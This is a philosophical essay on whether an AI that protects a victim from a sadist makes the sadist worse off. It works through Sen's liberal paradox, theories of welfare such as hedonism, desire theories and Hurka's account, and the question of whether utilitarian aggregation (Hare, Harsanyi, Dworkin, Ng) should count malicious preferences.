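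The rule's main problem is that it gives everyone a veto over any change. Very few changes in history would have passed it. Vaccination and the abolition of slavery would have failed, yet we don't conclude that they went badly. Cederborg makes a similar point about an economist who calls some policy a Pareto improvement. If someone objected that the policy was bad for people who want heretics to burn, the economist would probably say that satisfying such people isn't the job of economic policy. The economist has left their preferences out without saying so, but an AI that applied the definition literally would include them.

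### Sen's theorem

There is an older reason, unrelated to AI, to leave some preferences out of the Pareto standard. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen proved that even a tiny amount of personal liberty can conflict with the Pareto principle, which here means that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should prefer it too.

Sen's condition of minimal liberty requires that at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of outcomes. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) explains that the two outcomes in a pair are meant to differ only in something personal, such as the colour of that person's wallpaper. Sen's own example was whether you sleep on your back or your belly. He proved that no method of turning people's preferences into a social ranking can satisfy both minimal liberty and the Pareto principle for every set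 of preferences people might have.

His proof uses two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would enjoy it even more if Prude had to. There are three possible outcomes:

- Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's business, so "nobody reads" beats "Prude reads".
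- Whether Lewd reads the book or nobody does is Lewd's business, so "Lewd reads" beats "nobody reads".
- Both of them prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by the Pareto principle "Prude reads" beats "Lewd reads".

An essay at Econlib points out that the result is a circle in which every outcome ranks below another. If society respects both men's liberty, Lewd reads the book, although both prefer that Prude read it.

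One complaint about the example is that the two choices aren't separate. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) notes that at most one of the two men can read the book, whereas the colour of one man's bathroom doesn't affect anyone else's. The philosopher Allan Gibbard gave an example without this problem. Two neighbours hate each other. She loves blue and hates red, he loves green and hates yellow, and each would accept a house in the colour they hate if the other had to do the same. If each chooses for themselves, she paints her house blue and he paints his green. But both would prefer that her house were red and his yellow, so the Pareto principle favours giving each of them the colour they hate.

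Suppose two sadists each care more about the other's agony than about their own comfort. Both would rather be in agony together than comfortable together, so torturing both would be a Pareto improvement over leaving them in peace. The Pareto standard can therefore be too easy to meet as well as too hard, and meeting it doesn't show that a world is good for the people in it.

Sam and Victor alone don't create this conflict. Victor doesn't want to suffer, so there is no unanimous wish to override. The mathematician Julian Blau showed that the conflict arises only when people have nosy preferences, meaning preferences about each other's affairs. A terminal preference that someone else suffer is an extreme example.

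There are several ways to resolve this conflict. Sen suggested that liberty may ultimately depend on people "developing individual values that respect each other's personal choices". That would work, but it relies on there being no sadists. He also suggested giving up the Pareto principle in some cases, for instance by ignoring unanimous agreement when it rests on nosy preferences. The economist in Cederborg's example does this without admitting it.

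Gibbard's solution was to let people trade their rights. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promised to leave it alone, and nobody would have violated anyone's liberty. This seems fine when the trade is about novels or house paint, but the two sadists could also sign a contract to torture each other. An AI able to enforce that contract would need some further reason to refuse.

Mapping Ignorance reports that the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that the conflict can still arise when each person can describe the same events in their own way. Allowing this had been another hope for making the conflict disappear.

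*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Sen's theorem to AI systems that learn from people's ratings of their answers. In its example, two raters compare three possible answers to whether a political party is fascist: yes, no and "it's complicated". The theorem fits this example poorly, because what an AI tells the public about a party isn't either rater's private business the way wallpaper is. It fits Victor's case much better, since few things are more personal than whether you are in pain.

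### "AGI goes well for humans" in the 2026 forum debate

From 23 to 29 March 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, held a debate on the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals." Before the wording was settled, the organiser asked readers in *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic* (Tremlett, 2026) whether "goes well" should mean that humans are in control or merely that they aren't extinct. In *AGI & Animals* (Tremlett, 2026), he let participants decide for themselves. He also hosted a live discussion, *AGI & Animals Symposium* (Tremlett, 2026). Participants across the three pages used "goes well" in very different ways.

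| Participant | What "goes well for humans" means | Closest standard |
|---|---|---|
| titotal | Humans are doing fine | High welfare, with a fairly low bar |
| Federica Monte | Better than the status quo | Pareto improvement, if it holds for each person |
| Ronak Mehta | We all get as much uplift as we like, in a world without scarcity | Full satisfaction |
| MaxRa | Human values do well, after further refinement | Full satisfaction, for humanity as a whole |
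| Camille | AGI pursues something like CEV | Full satisfaction of people's considered wishes, where these agree |
| Whitney Peng | Food and water go first to basic needs, then according to wealth or contribution | Fair treatment |
| Babel | Moral progress continues, as well as humans surviving | None of the four |
| Alistair Stewart | Intense suffering ends, humans probably stay empowered, and no elite runs everyone else's life | High welfare and fair treatment |

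These differences affected how people voted. Simon Eckerström Liedholm, who works on wild animal welfare, gave only about a 30 per cent chance that AGI would go well for animals if it went well for humans. He thought the most likely way for it to go well for humans was for developers to align it with something like current human values, which tolerate a great deal of animal suffering. Lee Wall thought AGI would have gone badly for humans if it permanently entrenched current values, so many of the futures that worried Eckerström Liedholm wouldn't count as going well for humans. Wall warned in Tremlett's symposium that such differences would produce a lot of false disagreement in the debate.

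Wall also asked how many people or groups want suffering for its own sake, since AGI could empower malevolent people as well as kind ones. Stewart, who works at the Center for Reducing Suffering, replied that he wasn't sure what it means for AGI to go well for humans if some of them are sadists. He asked whether AGI would be going well for the sadists if it protected everyone else from them.

Most of the definitions in the table don't answer him, because they are about humans as a group. Humanity can be doing fine while Sam is worse off, but also while Victor is in agony. Stewart wrote that even an "AGI Omelas" would not count as AGI going well, referring to Ursula Le Guin's story about a happy city that depends on the misery of one child.

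Stewart's definition of AGI going well suggests that the future can be good for everyone even if some people want others to suffer. He wants intense suffering to end and people to keep some power over how their lives go. A sadist could have both without a victim, unless his disappointment amounted to intense suffering.

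## Is a sadist worse off when the victims are protected?

If an AI keeps Victor safe, Sam doesn't get what he wants, but his life doesn't necessarily go worse. People often want things that would do them no good or that have little to do with their own lives. So c, the amount Sam loses when Victor stops suffering, might be large, zero or negative. It depends on what makes a life good for the person living it, which philosophers call welfare or well-being.

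Most theories of welfare belong to one of three families. Hedonists think that only pleasure and pain matter. Desire theorists think that a life goes well when the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists think that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. To see what each implies for Sam, compare two worlds where he has the same health, money and friends. In one, Victor suffers as Sam wishes, and in the other Victor is safe. (If the second world is worse for Sam, it is a further question whether anyone should give that any weight.)

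### Hedonism

According to hedonism, protecting Victor makes Sam worse off only by depriving him of the pleasure he would have taken in Victor's suffering, and by any annoyance he feels at seeing Victor comfortable. Suppose the pleasure is worth 5 and the annoyance makes him worse off by 2. Then anything else that gives him 7, perhaps a long holiday or a new friend, leaves him as well off as if he had got his way. The strength of his wish matters only through how he feels. Whether Victor actually suffers doesn't affect Sam's well-being either, since Sam would enjoy a convincing rumour of Victor's agony just as much.

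The loss may also be smaller than Sam expects. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, called the pleasure of malice "wretched" in a footnote to his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, but he thought that, taken by itself, it is as good as any other equally intense pleasure. He also thought it must be impure, by which he meant that pain is likely to follow. The laboratory studies by Chester and colleagues offer some support, linking sadism to worse feelings after aggression. If those feelings outweigh the thrill, Sam is better off when Victor is safe.

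Law (2008) argues in *Evil Pleasure is Good for You!* that guilt is a weak reason to deny that sadists benefit from their pleasure. Perhaps many sadists are like addicts, who feel a brief thrill followed by guilt and self-disgust, but there is no obvious reason to think all of them are. Even for those who are, the thrill was a benefit, though the guilt and self-disgust outweighed it.

### Smart's deluded sadist

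Many people find it hard to believe that the thrill is a benefit at all. J. J. C. Smart tested this in his half of *Utilitarianism For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973) by imagining a universe with only one conscious being. This being falsely believes that there are others in terrible pain, and the thought delights him. Smart asked whether this universe is better or worse than one with nobody in it, and whether it is worse than one whose only inhabitant has the same false beliefs but is sad about them.

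Smart preferred the universe with the deluded sadist because the sadist is happy and there is nobody for him to harm. He was answering Moore, who held in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that delight in other people's pain is a great evil in itself, even if the pain is imaginary. Moore's principle of organic unities holds that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. Pleasure may therefore be harmless on its own, but adding it to the thought of torture can make the whole state of mind worse.

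Smart's rough formula for Moore's view shows how this could work. If x is how pleasant an experience is, and y and z are its other qualities, its value is (x + 1) × y × z. If y is −2 because the experience is about torture, and z is 1, then the value with no pleasure (x = 0) is −2. If x rises to 4, the value falls to −10, so the experience gets worse as the sadist enjoys it more. For a hedonist, the same increase in pleasure would raise the value by 4.

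Smart admitted that the deluded sadist is repugnant, but thought he could explain why. If someone had given us an electric shock every time we tasted cheese as children, we would now find cheese disgusting in itself. Similarly, sadists in our world almost always do harm, so we learn to dislike sadism without thinking about its effects. If some odd law of psychology made every sadist's plans backfire and do a great deal of good, we would think better of sadists.

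This is a plausible explanation of the repugnance, but a similar one would cast doubt on the opposite intuition. Most of the pleasures we know come from food, friends, work and play, which are usually good for us in other ways. Perhaps we learned to approve of pleasure by association, and wrongly extend that approval to the sadist's pleasure. Knowing where an intuition comes from doesn't tell us whether it is correct.

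Smart and Moore were also comparing universes, whereas we want to know how well Sam's life goes for him. Fletcher (2008), in *The Consistency of Qualitative Hedonism*, separates hedonism about what makes outcomes good from hedonism about what makes a life good for someone. Moore could reject the first and still accept that the deluded sadist's life is good for him. Smart says Moore would have agreed that the sadist is happy. The being who grieves over imaginary torture is probably a better person than the one who enjoys it, but hardly anyone who cared only about their own welfare would choose to be the one who grieves.

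A man dying in hospital believes, in his delirium, that someone is torturing his old enemies down the corridor, and he is delighted. His nurse could give him a drug that would clear his head and leave him feeling nothing much for his last hour. If she cares only about him, it seems more natural for her to leave him alone, though people who agree with Moore may think the drug would benefit him.

### Is malicious pleasure good for the person who feels it?

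The philosopher Irwin Goldstein argued in *Pleasure and pain* (1989) that all pleasure is good in itself and all pain is bad in itself. In his earlier thesis, *Pleasure, Pain, and Emotion* (1979), he treated being good as part of the nature of pleasure and being bad as part of the nature of pain. In *Malicious Pleasure Evaluated* (2003), he defended the view that pleasure is unconditionally good against critics who point to malicious pleasure.

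The best argument for this is probably the comparison with pain. A torturer with toothache may deserve no sympathy, but the toothache is still bad for him. If a pain is bad for someone however wicked he is, it would be odd if a pleasure were good for him only when he behaved well. One objection is that not every pain seems bad, since we wouldn't want to feel nothing when a friend dies. But someone with Goldstein's view can answer that grief is bad in that it hurts and good in that it is part of caring about the friend. Sam's delight could likewise be good for him in that it is pleasant, and terrible in every other respect.

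Law proposes a direct test, comparing two people whose lives are identical except that only one has the sadistic pleasure. He imagines three people near a public torture session. A decent person sees it and feels sick, a sadist sees it and enjoys it, and a second sadist, who would have enjoyed it, walks past without noticing. Law grants that the decent person is the best off, because cruelty closes off many other sources of happiness. But he thinks the sadist who missed the torture is worse off than the one who saw it, since both have the same bad character and only the one who saw it got any pleasure from it.

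When an AI protects Victor, it puts Sam in the position of the sadist who walked past. We could call Sam lucky, because watching would have made him crueller and so less able to enjoy other things. Law replies that both sadists in his example may already be as cruel as they can be, so one more torture session makes no difference. That works for his example, but it may not matter much for real people. If cruelty becomes more enjoyable with practice, as Baumeister and Campbell propose, most sadists could probably still become crueller.

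Fletcher thinks our reactions to such cases don't separate the pleasure from the act and its victim. He describes two dentists who pull a tooth as painlessly as they can. One feels nothing, and the other secretly enjoys the pain he can't avoid causing. The patient feels the same pain either way. In this case, it seems less absurd to say that the pleasure is good for the second dentist.

A hedonist who still dislikes this result can change the theory. According to Law, Fred Feldman worked out a version in which a pleasure's value depends on whether its object deserves to be enjoyed. Sam would then lose little or nothing when Victor is safe. But Feldman was mainly showing that a hedonist could hold such a view consistently. This version gives the answer most people want about torture without explaining why the pleasure should do Sam less good.

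### Desire theories

Sam loses much more on a simple desire theory. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) sets out a version in which every satisfied terminal desire is good for the person who has it and every frustrated one is bad for them, by an amount equal to the desire's strength. If Sam's desire for Victor's suffering has a strength of 5, he gets +5 if Victor suffers and −5 if he doesn't. The difference is 10, whether or not Sam would have enjoyed the suffering.

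Sam's frustrated desire may not count as a negative. Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, asks whether, if satisfied desires are good, the corresponding bad is failing to get what you want or getting what you are averse to. If only the second is bad, Sam merely misses out on his +5, unless he is also averse to Victor being comfortable.

On the unrestricted version of the theory, all of a person's desires count, whatever they are about. Derek Parfit objected to this view in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. He imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, feeling sorry for him and strongly wanting him to recover. The stranger later recovers, but Parfit never hears of it. The unrestricted theory implies that the recovery made Parfit's life go better. Parfit found this implausible and rejected the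 theory for that reason.

The same problem arises when the desire is malicious. Suppose Sam takes a dislike to a man on a train and wants him to die in pain. The man recovers and lives happily on another continent, and Sam never finds out. If the unrestricted theory is right, Sam's life has been going worse ever since, or at least for as long as he kept wanting the man to die. (Heathwood counts a desire as satisfied only if the person still has it when what they want happens.) It is hard to see what has gone wrong in Sam's life. *The problems of defective desires, dead sea apples, and intrinsically quirky desires* nevertheless defends the unrestricted theory, even for repugnant desires.

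Hatred of large groups makes the theory harder to apply. If Dennis wants every one of the two million members of Ruth's church to suffer, we could count one frustrated desire or two million. If we count two million, nothing else in his life would affect his welfare much by comparison. The same problem arises for a kind person who wants everyone in the world to have enough to eat, because it comes from letting a person's welfare depend on the lives of people they will never meet.

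### "That he suffers" and "that I hurt him"

Parfit's alternative, which he called the Success Theory, counts only desires about our own lives. A wish that Victor suffer is about Victor's life, so Sam loses nothing when it goes unfulfilled. He may still be annoyed, but that counts only because he would rather not feel annoyed. This seems to solve the problem without any moral judgement on what Sam wants. The theory excludes his wish for the same reason it excludes Parfit's wish for the stranger to get well.

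But Sam may want to be the one who hurts Victor. That desire is about what Sam does with his life, and it is hard to exclude without excluding many other desires. Parfit's example of a desire that counts is a parent's desire to give his children a good start. If his mistakes as a parent ruin their lives, his own life has failed in a way that mattered to him, even if he is in exile and never hears of it. A desire to be a successful tormentor has the same form. So if Sam wants to do the hurting himself, protecting Victor makes Sam's life worse on the Success Theory.

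A stricter test of what is "about" someone's life doesn't obviously help. The philosopher Mark Overvold proposed counting only desires that couldn't come true unless the person existed. Sam's desire to hurt Victor passes, since Sam can't hurt anyone if he doesn't exist. His desire "that I live in a world where Victor suffers" also passes, although it only adds Sam to the excluded desire that Victor suffer. We could reject this second desire as a trick of wording, but not the first, because many people do care whether they take revenge themselves or learn that the person was hit by a bus.

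If Sam wants Victor's suffering to be his own doing, we lose what he wants when we split his desire into a desire to do something powerful and skilful and a desire that Victor suffer. The split would let the theory count only the first desire, which an AI could satisfy with some other challenge. But the same move would split a father's desire to raise a happy daughter into a desire to do some parenting and a separate desire, which wouldn't count, that she be happy.

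Under the Success Theory, then, a man who wants his enemy to burn in hell, and is content to leave it to God, loses nothing if there is no hell, but a man who wants to slap his enemy himself loses something if he never gets the chance. This is strange, because the first wish is far worse for the victim. Malice need not include a wish to do the harm oneself, as Hassan pointed out about Schopenhauer, so there may be many sadists of the first kind. On this theory, an AI could protect their victims without making the sadists' lives go any worse.

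### Desires that are bad to satisfy

Another approach is to call some desires defective, meaning that satisfying them does you no good. Heathwood replies that this confuses two kinds of badness. If you are thirsty and drink from a polluted river, you will get ill, so satisfying the desire is bad for you all things considered. But the drink is good for you in itself, as we can see by imagining your life only up to the point just before you get ill. A desire theorist can agree that you shouldn't drink the water, because the illness will frustrate many more of your desires.

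Satisfying a cruel desire is often bad for the sadist in the same way. If Sam attacks Victor, he may go to prison, lose his friends and spend years wishing he hadn't. Protecting Victor is then good for Sam on balance, even on the simplest desire theory. But if Sam could hurt Victor in secret with no consequences for himself, his desire would be no more defective on that theory than a desire for a glass of clean water. Heathwood generally replies to such cases that if the theory cannot count a desire as defective, the desire isn't really defective.

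Heathwood (2019) narrows the theory in a later paper, *Which Desires Are Relevant To Well‐being?*, arguing that a desire matters for welfare only if the person is genuinely attracted to its object, rather than just disposed to try to get it. This could make a big difference for retributive preferences. Someone who finds executions sickening, but feels that he must see justice done, may not be attracted to the murderer's suffering. If so, he loses nothing when the murderer is spared. Sam, who finds the idea of Victor's pain delicious, still loses something when Victor is protected.

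On the view in *A Hedonic Subjectivism* (2025), something is good for you if you take pleasure in it and bad for you if you take displeasure in it. Victor's suffering is therefore good for Sam when Sam enjoys it, and Victor's safety is bad for Sam when it upsets him. If Sam forgets about Victor, neither is true any more.

### What he would want if he knew more

Many desire theorists count only the desires a person would have with better information. The economist John Harsanyi gives an example in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it is the best treatment. Medicine A would cure him and B would do nothing. Harsanyi says that Ron would choose A if he knew the facts, and that his welfare depends on this informed preference.

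If Dennis wants Ruth to suffer only because he wrongly believes she poisoned his dog, he is in Ron's position. Protecting her does not make him worse off, because he would not want to hurt her if he knew the truth. Harsanyi also describes how we can transfer our feelings about one person to another without good reason. We may resent a bad teacher and, years later, dislike someone with the same accent. Some wishes to hurt strangers may have begun like this, and they too might disappear if the people who have them understood where they came from.

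He also sets aside "spurious" preferences, such as the compulsion of someone who washes his hands many times a day against his own deeper wishes. Some sadists may likewise hate their urge and wish they could get rid of it. But the preference of a sadist who knows what he wants and is happy with it isn't spurious in this sense.

Other versions set different conditions, and Murphy (1999) quotes two. Richard Brandt counted a desire as irrational if it couldn't survive repeated confrontation with the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Peter Railton said that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he knew everything about himself and his situation. On Railton's version, even if a fully informed Sam still enjoyed cruelty himself, he might well tell the actual Sam, who lives in a world where an AI protects everyone, to stop wanting Victor's suffering,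 because the wish can only make him miserable.

Railton's version might therefore imply that Sam loses nothing, even if no amount of knowledge would make him kind. Brandt's version implies this only if full information would remove the desire itself. It is uncertain whether cruel desires would survive full information, so it is also uncertain what these theories imply about any particular sadist.

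### Can cruelty be bad for the cruel person?

On the views discussed so far, Sam mostly loses something or nothing when Victor is protected, but many older writers thought he would gain. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates argues that doing wrong is worse for a person than suffering it, and that doing wrong and escaping punishment is worst of all. If he was right, an AI that stops Sam from hurting Victor benefits Sam too.

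An objective-list theory can have this result, depending on the list. If the list includes pleasure, friendship, knowledge and achievement but nothing about cruelty, Sam loses the pleasure when Victor is safe and keeps everything else. To show that he gains, we have to add that cruelty is bad for the person who practises it. Perfectionists, who think a good life consists in developing what is best in human nature, have a reason to add this, because they usually count concern for others among our best capacities.

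According to Law, Robert Adams holds that a good life is one of enjoying what is excellent. On this view, Sam doesn't benefit from enjoying Victor's agony, because it isn't excellent, and the enjoyment makes his life less excellent. Playford (2018) similarly argues in *No, It Isn’t*, a direct reply to Law, that virtuous pleasures are good for people but evil ones aren't. But many harmless pleasures have no excellent object. Law gives the example of throwing a screwed-up piece of paper into a bin from across the room. If someone enjoys this, their day goes very slightly better, even though a life spent doing it would be a poor one.

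Geoffrey Scarre tried to prove that sadistic satisfaction adds nothing to welfare. As Law sets out the argument, welfare requires self-respect, self-respect requires respect for others, and sadists fail to respect others. But many people treat one group terribly and have plenty of self-respect. A racist may be proud of his honesty in business, his devotion to his children and his kindness to animals. Scarre answers that the racist would have deeper self-respect and better relationships if he recognised everyone's humanity. Perhaps he would, but Law points out that he could still benefit from the self-respect and relationships he already has.

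Schopenhauer had a bleaker explanation of why the malicious person is badly off. Hassan argues that this account captures the common belief that malicious people's inner suffering explains their malice. If that belief is right, sadists tend to have bad lives, but protecting their victims would do little to change that. Sam would be just as unhappy and would lose his usual relief. Treating his unhappiness would help him.

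### Hurka's recursive account

Thomas Hurka's *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001) gives the most systematic version of the idea that loving evil is itself an evil. Hurka begins with a list of things that are good or evil in themselves, including pleasure and pain. He then adds that it is good to love a good thing or hate an evil thing for its own sake, and evil to love an evil thing or hate a good thing for its own sake. By "loving" something he means wanting it, pursuing it or taking pleasure in it.

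The account is recursive because its rules apply to their own results. Victor's pain is evil, so Sam's delight in it is evil too. If Sam's brother is pleased by Sam's delight, the brother's pleasure is another evil. If Sam's sister is horrified by Sam's delight, her horror is good, although it is unpleasant for her.

Hurka holds that Sam's pleasure is good as a pleasure but evil as a love of Victor's pain, so we have to weigh one against the other. Suppose the pleasure is worth +5 and loving the pain is worth −8. Sam's enjoyment then comes to −3 overall, and his life is better by 3 without it. Hurka also holds that an attitude is always less good or less evil than its object. So if Sam laughs when Victor stubs his toe, and the pain counts for only −2, the laughter can't be as bad as −2 and may easily be good on balance. Protecting Victor is therefore more likely to improve Sam's life if Sam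 wants something terrible than if he wants something petty.

However, wanting evil also counts as loving it, and an AI that kept Victor safe wouldn't stop Sam from wanting him to suffer. It would remove only Sam's delight in the suffering, and perhaps his attempts to cause it. The desire would go only if Sam changed.

The most common objection is that this describes a morally good life rather than a life that is good for the person living it. The two do seem different. A saint who dies in prison after years of torture has lived admirably, but it would be strange to say that his life went well for him. It may be just as strange to say that a cheerful, healthy and popular sadist is doing badly. Law makes a related distinction between whether a pleasure is good for you and whether a life full of such pleasures would be good. One more pleasure can make a life slightly better even if the life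 is still bad overall.

This objection is a serious problem for anyone who uses Hurka's account to argue that protection is good for Sam. It is not much of a problem for Hurka himself, because he was writing about what is good, not about welfare, and has long been sceptical of the idea of "good for" a person. A defender of the argument about Sam might point out that loving parents hope their children will be kind, and not only for other people's sake. That is some evidence that we think cruelty is bad for the cruel, though such parents may also be thinking that kind people have more friends.

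### Which theories count protection as a success for the sadist?

The table assumes that everything else in Sam's life stays the same when Victor is safe.

| Theory of welfare | Verdict on Sam | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Loses | Only the pleasure goes, so an equal one makes up for it; he gains if regret would have outweighed the thrill |
| Hedonism where evil objects make pleasure worthless | Loses nothing | Any displeasure he feels at Victor's safety must also count for nothing |
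| Unrestricted desire theory | Loses | He loses even if he never finds out, but could still gain if cruelty would have cost him other things he wants |
| Success Theory, if he wants Victor to suffer | Loses nothing | His wish is not about his own life |
| Success Theory, if he wants to hurt Victor himself | Loses | His wish is partly about what he does |
| Informed-desire theory | Loses or loses nothing | Whether he would still want it if he knew more |
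| Objective list that includes pleasure but not cruelty | Loses | Only the pleasure goes |
| Objective list or perfectionism where cruelty is bad for the cruel | Gains, if the cruelty is bad enough | How the badness of cruelty compares with the pleasure |
| Hurka's account, used as a theory of welfare | Usually gains if the suffering is severe | How evil the delight is compared with how pleasant it is |

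On the views where Sam gains, protecting Victor is good for both of them. Sam would probably disagree, but he would be wrong about his own good, as Ron was about his medicine. On the views where Sam loses nothing, protecting Victor doesn't in itself benefit him, but he has no grounds for saying that it made his life worse. A sadist who accepted the Success Theory, and wanted only that Victor suffer, would have to admit that his life was going as well as ever, however furious he was.

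On the remaining views, Sam could truthfully say that Victor's protection was not a success for him. But AGI might still have gone well for him overall, since its other benefits could outweigh the loss. If hedonism is right, they probably would for most sadists, because one enemy's pain can give only so much pleasure. On the unrestricted desire theory, the loss could be far larger, because a fanatic may want his enemies' suffering more than he wants anything for himself.

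## Should a sadist's loss count against a victim's protection?

Protecting Victor may leave Sam worse off, depending on what makes a life go well. Even if it does, it doesn't follow that anyone should weigh Sam's loss against Victor's safety. But utilitarians do weigh it, because they judge outcomes by adding up everyone's welfare, or how far people get what they want, and that sum includes Sam's loss.

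Counting a sadist's loss rarely matters when there is one sadist and one victim, because torture usually hurts the victim far more than it pleases the torturer. It matters more when a crowd enjoys the torture. Suppose torture lowers Victor's welfare by 1,000 units and raises each spectator's by 1. Then the gains of 1,000 spectators exactly offset his loss, and the gains of 1,001 justify the torture.

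If each spectator enjoys the torture less, more spectators can make up the difference. At a hundredth of a unit each, just over 100,000 would outweigh the victim's loss. The Colosseum in Rome held about 50,000 people, so at 1 unit each, a full crowd's enjoyment would justify torturing 49 victims. And if satisfied desires are good for people whether or not they find out, the spectators don't have to watch.

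### Side effects, substitutes and Hare's two levels

In his chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), the philosopher R. M. Hare defends counting cruel desires along with everyone's other desires. He thinks a moral judgement must apply to every similar case, whichever person you are in it. So you should imagine being Victor, with Victor's desires, and then being Sam, with Sam's, and give both equal weight. Hare corrects desires only for ignorance and confusion, and if Sam would still want Victor to suffer after that correction, his desire counts.

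He gives three reasons to expect the sadist to lose anyway. Victims' suffering is normally greater than sadists' pleasure, sadists can often find other pleasures or even be cured, and letting sadists have their way has enormous side effects.

The first reason works for one sadist but not for a crowd. The second works for a crowd if the spectators would enjoy a football match just as much, since the match would spare Victor 1,000 units of pain. But if they would enjoy the match only half as much, each gains an extra half unit from the torture, and 2,001 spectators are enough to justify it. A football match wouldn't satisfy someone who actually wants Victor to suffer.

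Side effects are probably enough to condemn any real regime of public torture. People would be afraid of being next, victims' families would grieve, and spectators might become crueller. But these effects mostly disappear if the victim has no family and the spectators live far away and keep quiet about it. It is also strange to rely on them, since torturing Victor is surely wrong mainly because of what it does to him.

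Hare argues that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about such cases. He distinguishes two levels of moral thinking. At level 1 we follow fairly simple principles, such as a ban on torture, which we learned as children and feel terrible about breaking. We need them because we are often hurried, ignorant or tempted to make exceptions for ourselves. At level 2 we work out what would be best in a particular case, with plenty of time and all the facts, and choose which level-1 principles to teach. Our horror at the Colosseum calculation comes from level 1. Hare thinks this horror is well suited to real cases, but that it is unfair to use it against utilitarianism in a case that will never arise.

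Hare treats fanatics the same way. If a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews were strong enough to outweigh all the suffering this would cause them, his theory implies that it ought to be satisfied. But he says no actual Nazi had a desire that strong.

That seems right, but in a crowd, no one's desire has to be that strong. A few million people who would mildly prefer a small minority to suffer might be enough, and there have been many such majorities in history. Hare's two levels explain why a utilitarian should feel horror at torture and teach it to children. But at level 2, the sadists' wishes still count and could still outweigh the victims'. Hare adds that, with superhuman knowledge of the facts, level-2 thinking could in principle settle any case. An AI with something close to such knowledge would need simple rules less than we do.

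### Harsanyi leaves malice out

Harsanyi, who wanted to count what people would prefer if they were well informed, thought that this correction wasn't enough. In his chapter of the same collection, he says we must also leave out "all clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". If we do, the crowd calculation comes to −1,000 however many spectators there are. (The AI researcher Stuart Russell has suggested a similar exclusion for machines that learn human preferences.)

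Harsanyi argues that all our moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill and sympathy. However much goodwill I have towards Sam, it can't oblige me to help him hurt Victor out of malice. Sam still belongs to the moral community, and his health, friendships and hobbies count as much as anyone's. Harsanyi excludes only the hostile part of his personality.

Goodwill towards Sam may include being sorry when he is disappointed, whatever the disappointment is about. But it doesn't seem to require us to weigh that sorrow against our goodwill towards Victor, even if Victor would usually win. A mother whose two sons hate each other may love both and be sad that both are angry, without treating the elder's hatred as a reason, even a weak one, to hurt the younger.

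The political philosopher Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, defends this kind of cleaning against people who would rather rely on rights. A right to be free from torture protects Victor whatever the sum is, but it leaves Sam's sadism in the sum. Goodin thinks we should see whether we can clean the preferences themselves before we fall back on rights. He says we hesitate only because we know so little about what preferences consist of. Economists usually treat a preference as a place in someone's ranking of outcomes and don't ask what lies behind it.

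It often helps to ask a sadist how he feels about his urge. If he hates it, ignoring it leaves out only something he rejects himself. But if he is happy with what he wants, we would need some other reason to ignore his wish, such as Harsanyi's.

### Dworkin and Ng on counting people once

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to a much wider class of preferences in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished personal preferences, about which goods and opportunities you get yourself, from external preferences, about which ones other people get. If a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre counts the wishes of non-swimmers who admire athletes and want them to have a pool, each swimmer benefits twice, once from his own preference and once from an admirer's. Dworkin called this double counting. Contempt has the opposite effect, because if many people want scarce medicine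 to go to white patients, a black patient may lose it because others think less of him, even if he needs it more.

In *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, the economist Ng (1999) illustrates the double counting with numbers. Suppose one person cares only about her own welfare, while a second cares about his own and, half as much, about hers. One outcome gives them 2 and 7 units of welfare, and another gives them 6 and 2. The first outcome has more total welfare, 9 against 8. But if we add up preferences instead, the second person's score includes half of the first person's welfare, and the totals become 10 and 11. The ranking reverses because the first person's welfare now counts one and a half times, and Ng thinks we should count it only once.

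The same arithmetic works for malice. Suppose protecting Victor gives him 10 units of welfare, and Sam dislikes Victor's welfare half as strongly as he likes his own. Victor's 10 and Sam's −5 add up to 5, so Victor counts for half a person. With two people like Sam, Victor's welfare counts for nothing, and with three, the total goes up when he suffers.

But Ng doesn't exclude everything that depends on other people. He separates "minding", where someone else's fate changes how you feel, from "concerning", where you care about it beyond any effect on your feelings. In his example, a devil makes you press one of two buttons. The first gives you 1,000 trillion units of happiness and sends everyone else to hell. The second gives you 999 trillion and everyone else a pleasant life. You will forget the choice at once, so you won't feel guilty. Ng expects most people to press the second button, even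 though it is slightly worse for them. A sadist with a bare wish for suffering would instead give up some happiness to send an enemy to hell, even if he would never remember it.

Ng would count minding and ignore concerning. Grief is an example of minding. If either a woman with no close friends or a woman with a large and loving family has to die, he thinks most people would hope the second survives, because her family's grief is extra suffering. But Sam's delight at Victor's pain is also a feeling, so Ng has to count it too. His proposal therefore protects Victor from any number of sadists who never learn what happens to him, but not from a crowd that enjoys watching. Ng allows that side effects and practical difficulties may force us to ignore many such feelings in practice, which brings him back to Hare's position.

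### A father who wants a murderer to suffer

These views differ most over people who aren't obviously malicious. For example, a man might want his daughter's killer to suffer in prison even if this deters nobody, and he would feel some relief if it happened.

Hare would weigh both the wish and the relief against the killer's suffering. One father's wish and relief would probably not outweigh a lifetime of misery, but those of a whole country of angry newspaper readers might.

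Harsanyi's list of excluded preferences includes resentment, so it seems to cover both. But the father may say he bears the killer no ill will and only wants justice, and then an argument about malice doesn't clearly apply to him. Harsanyi's later view would still exclude his preference, because Ng reports that in 1995 Harsanyi suggested excluding all external preferences, even altruistic ones.

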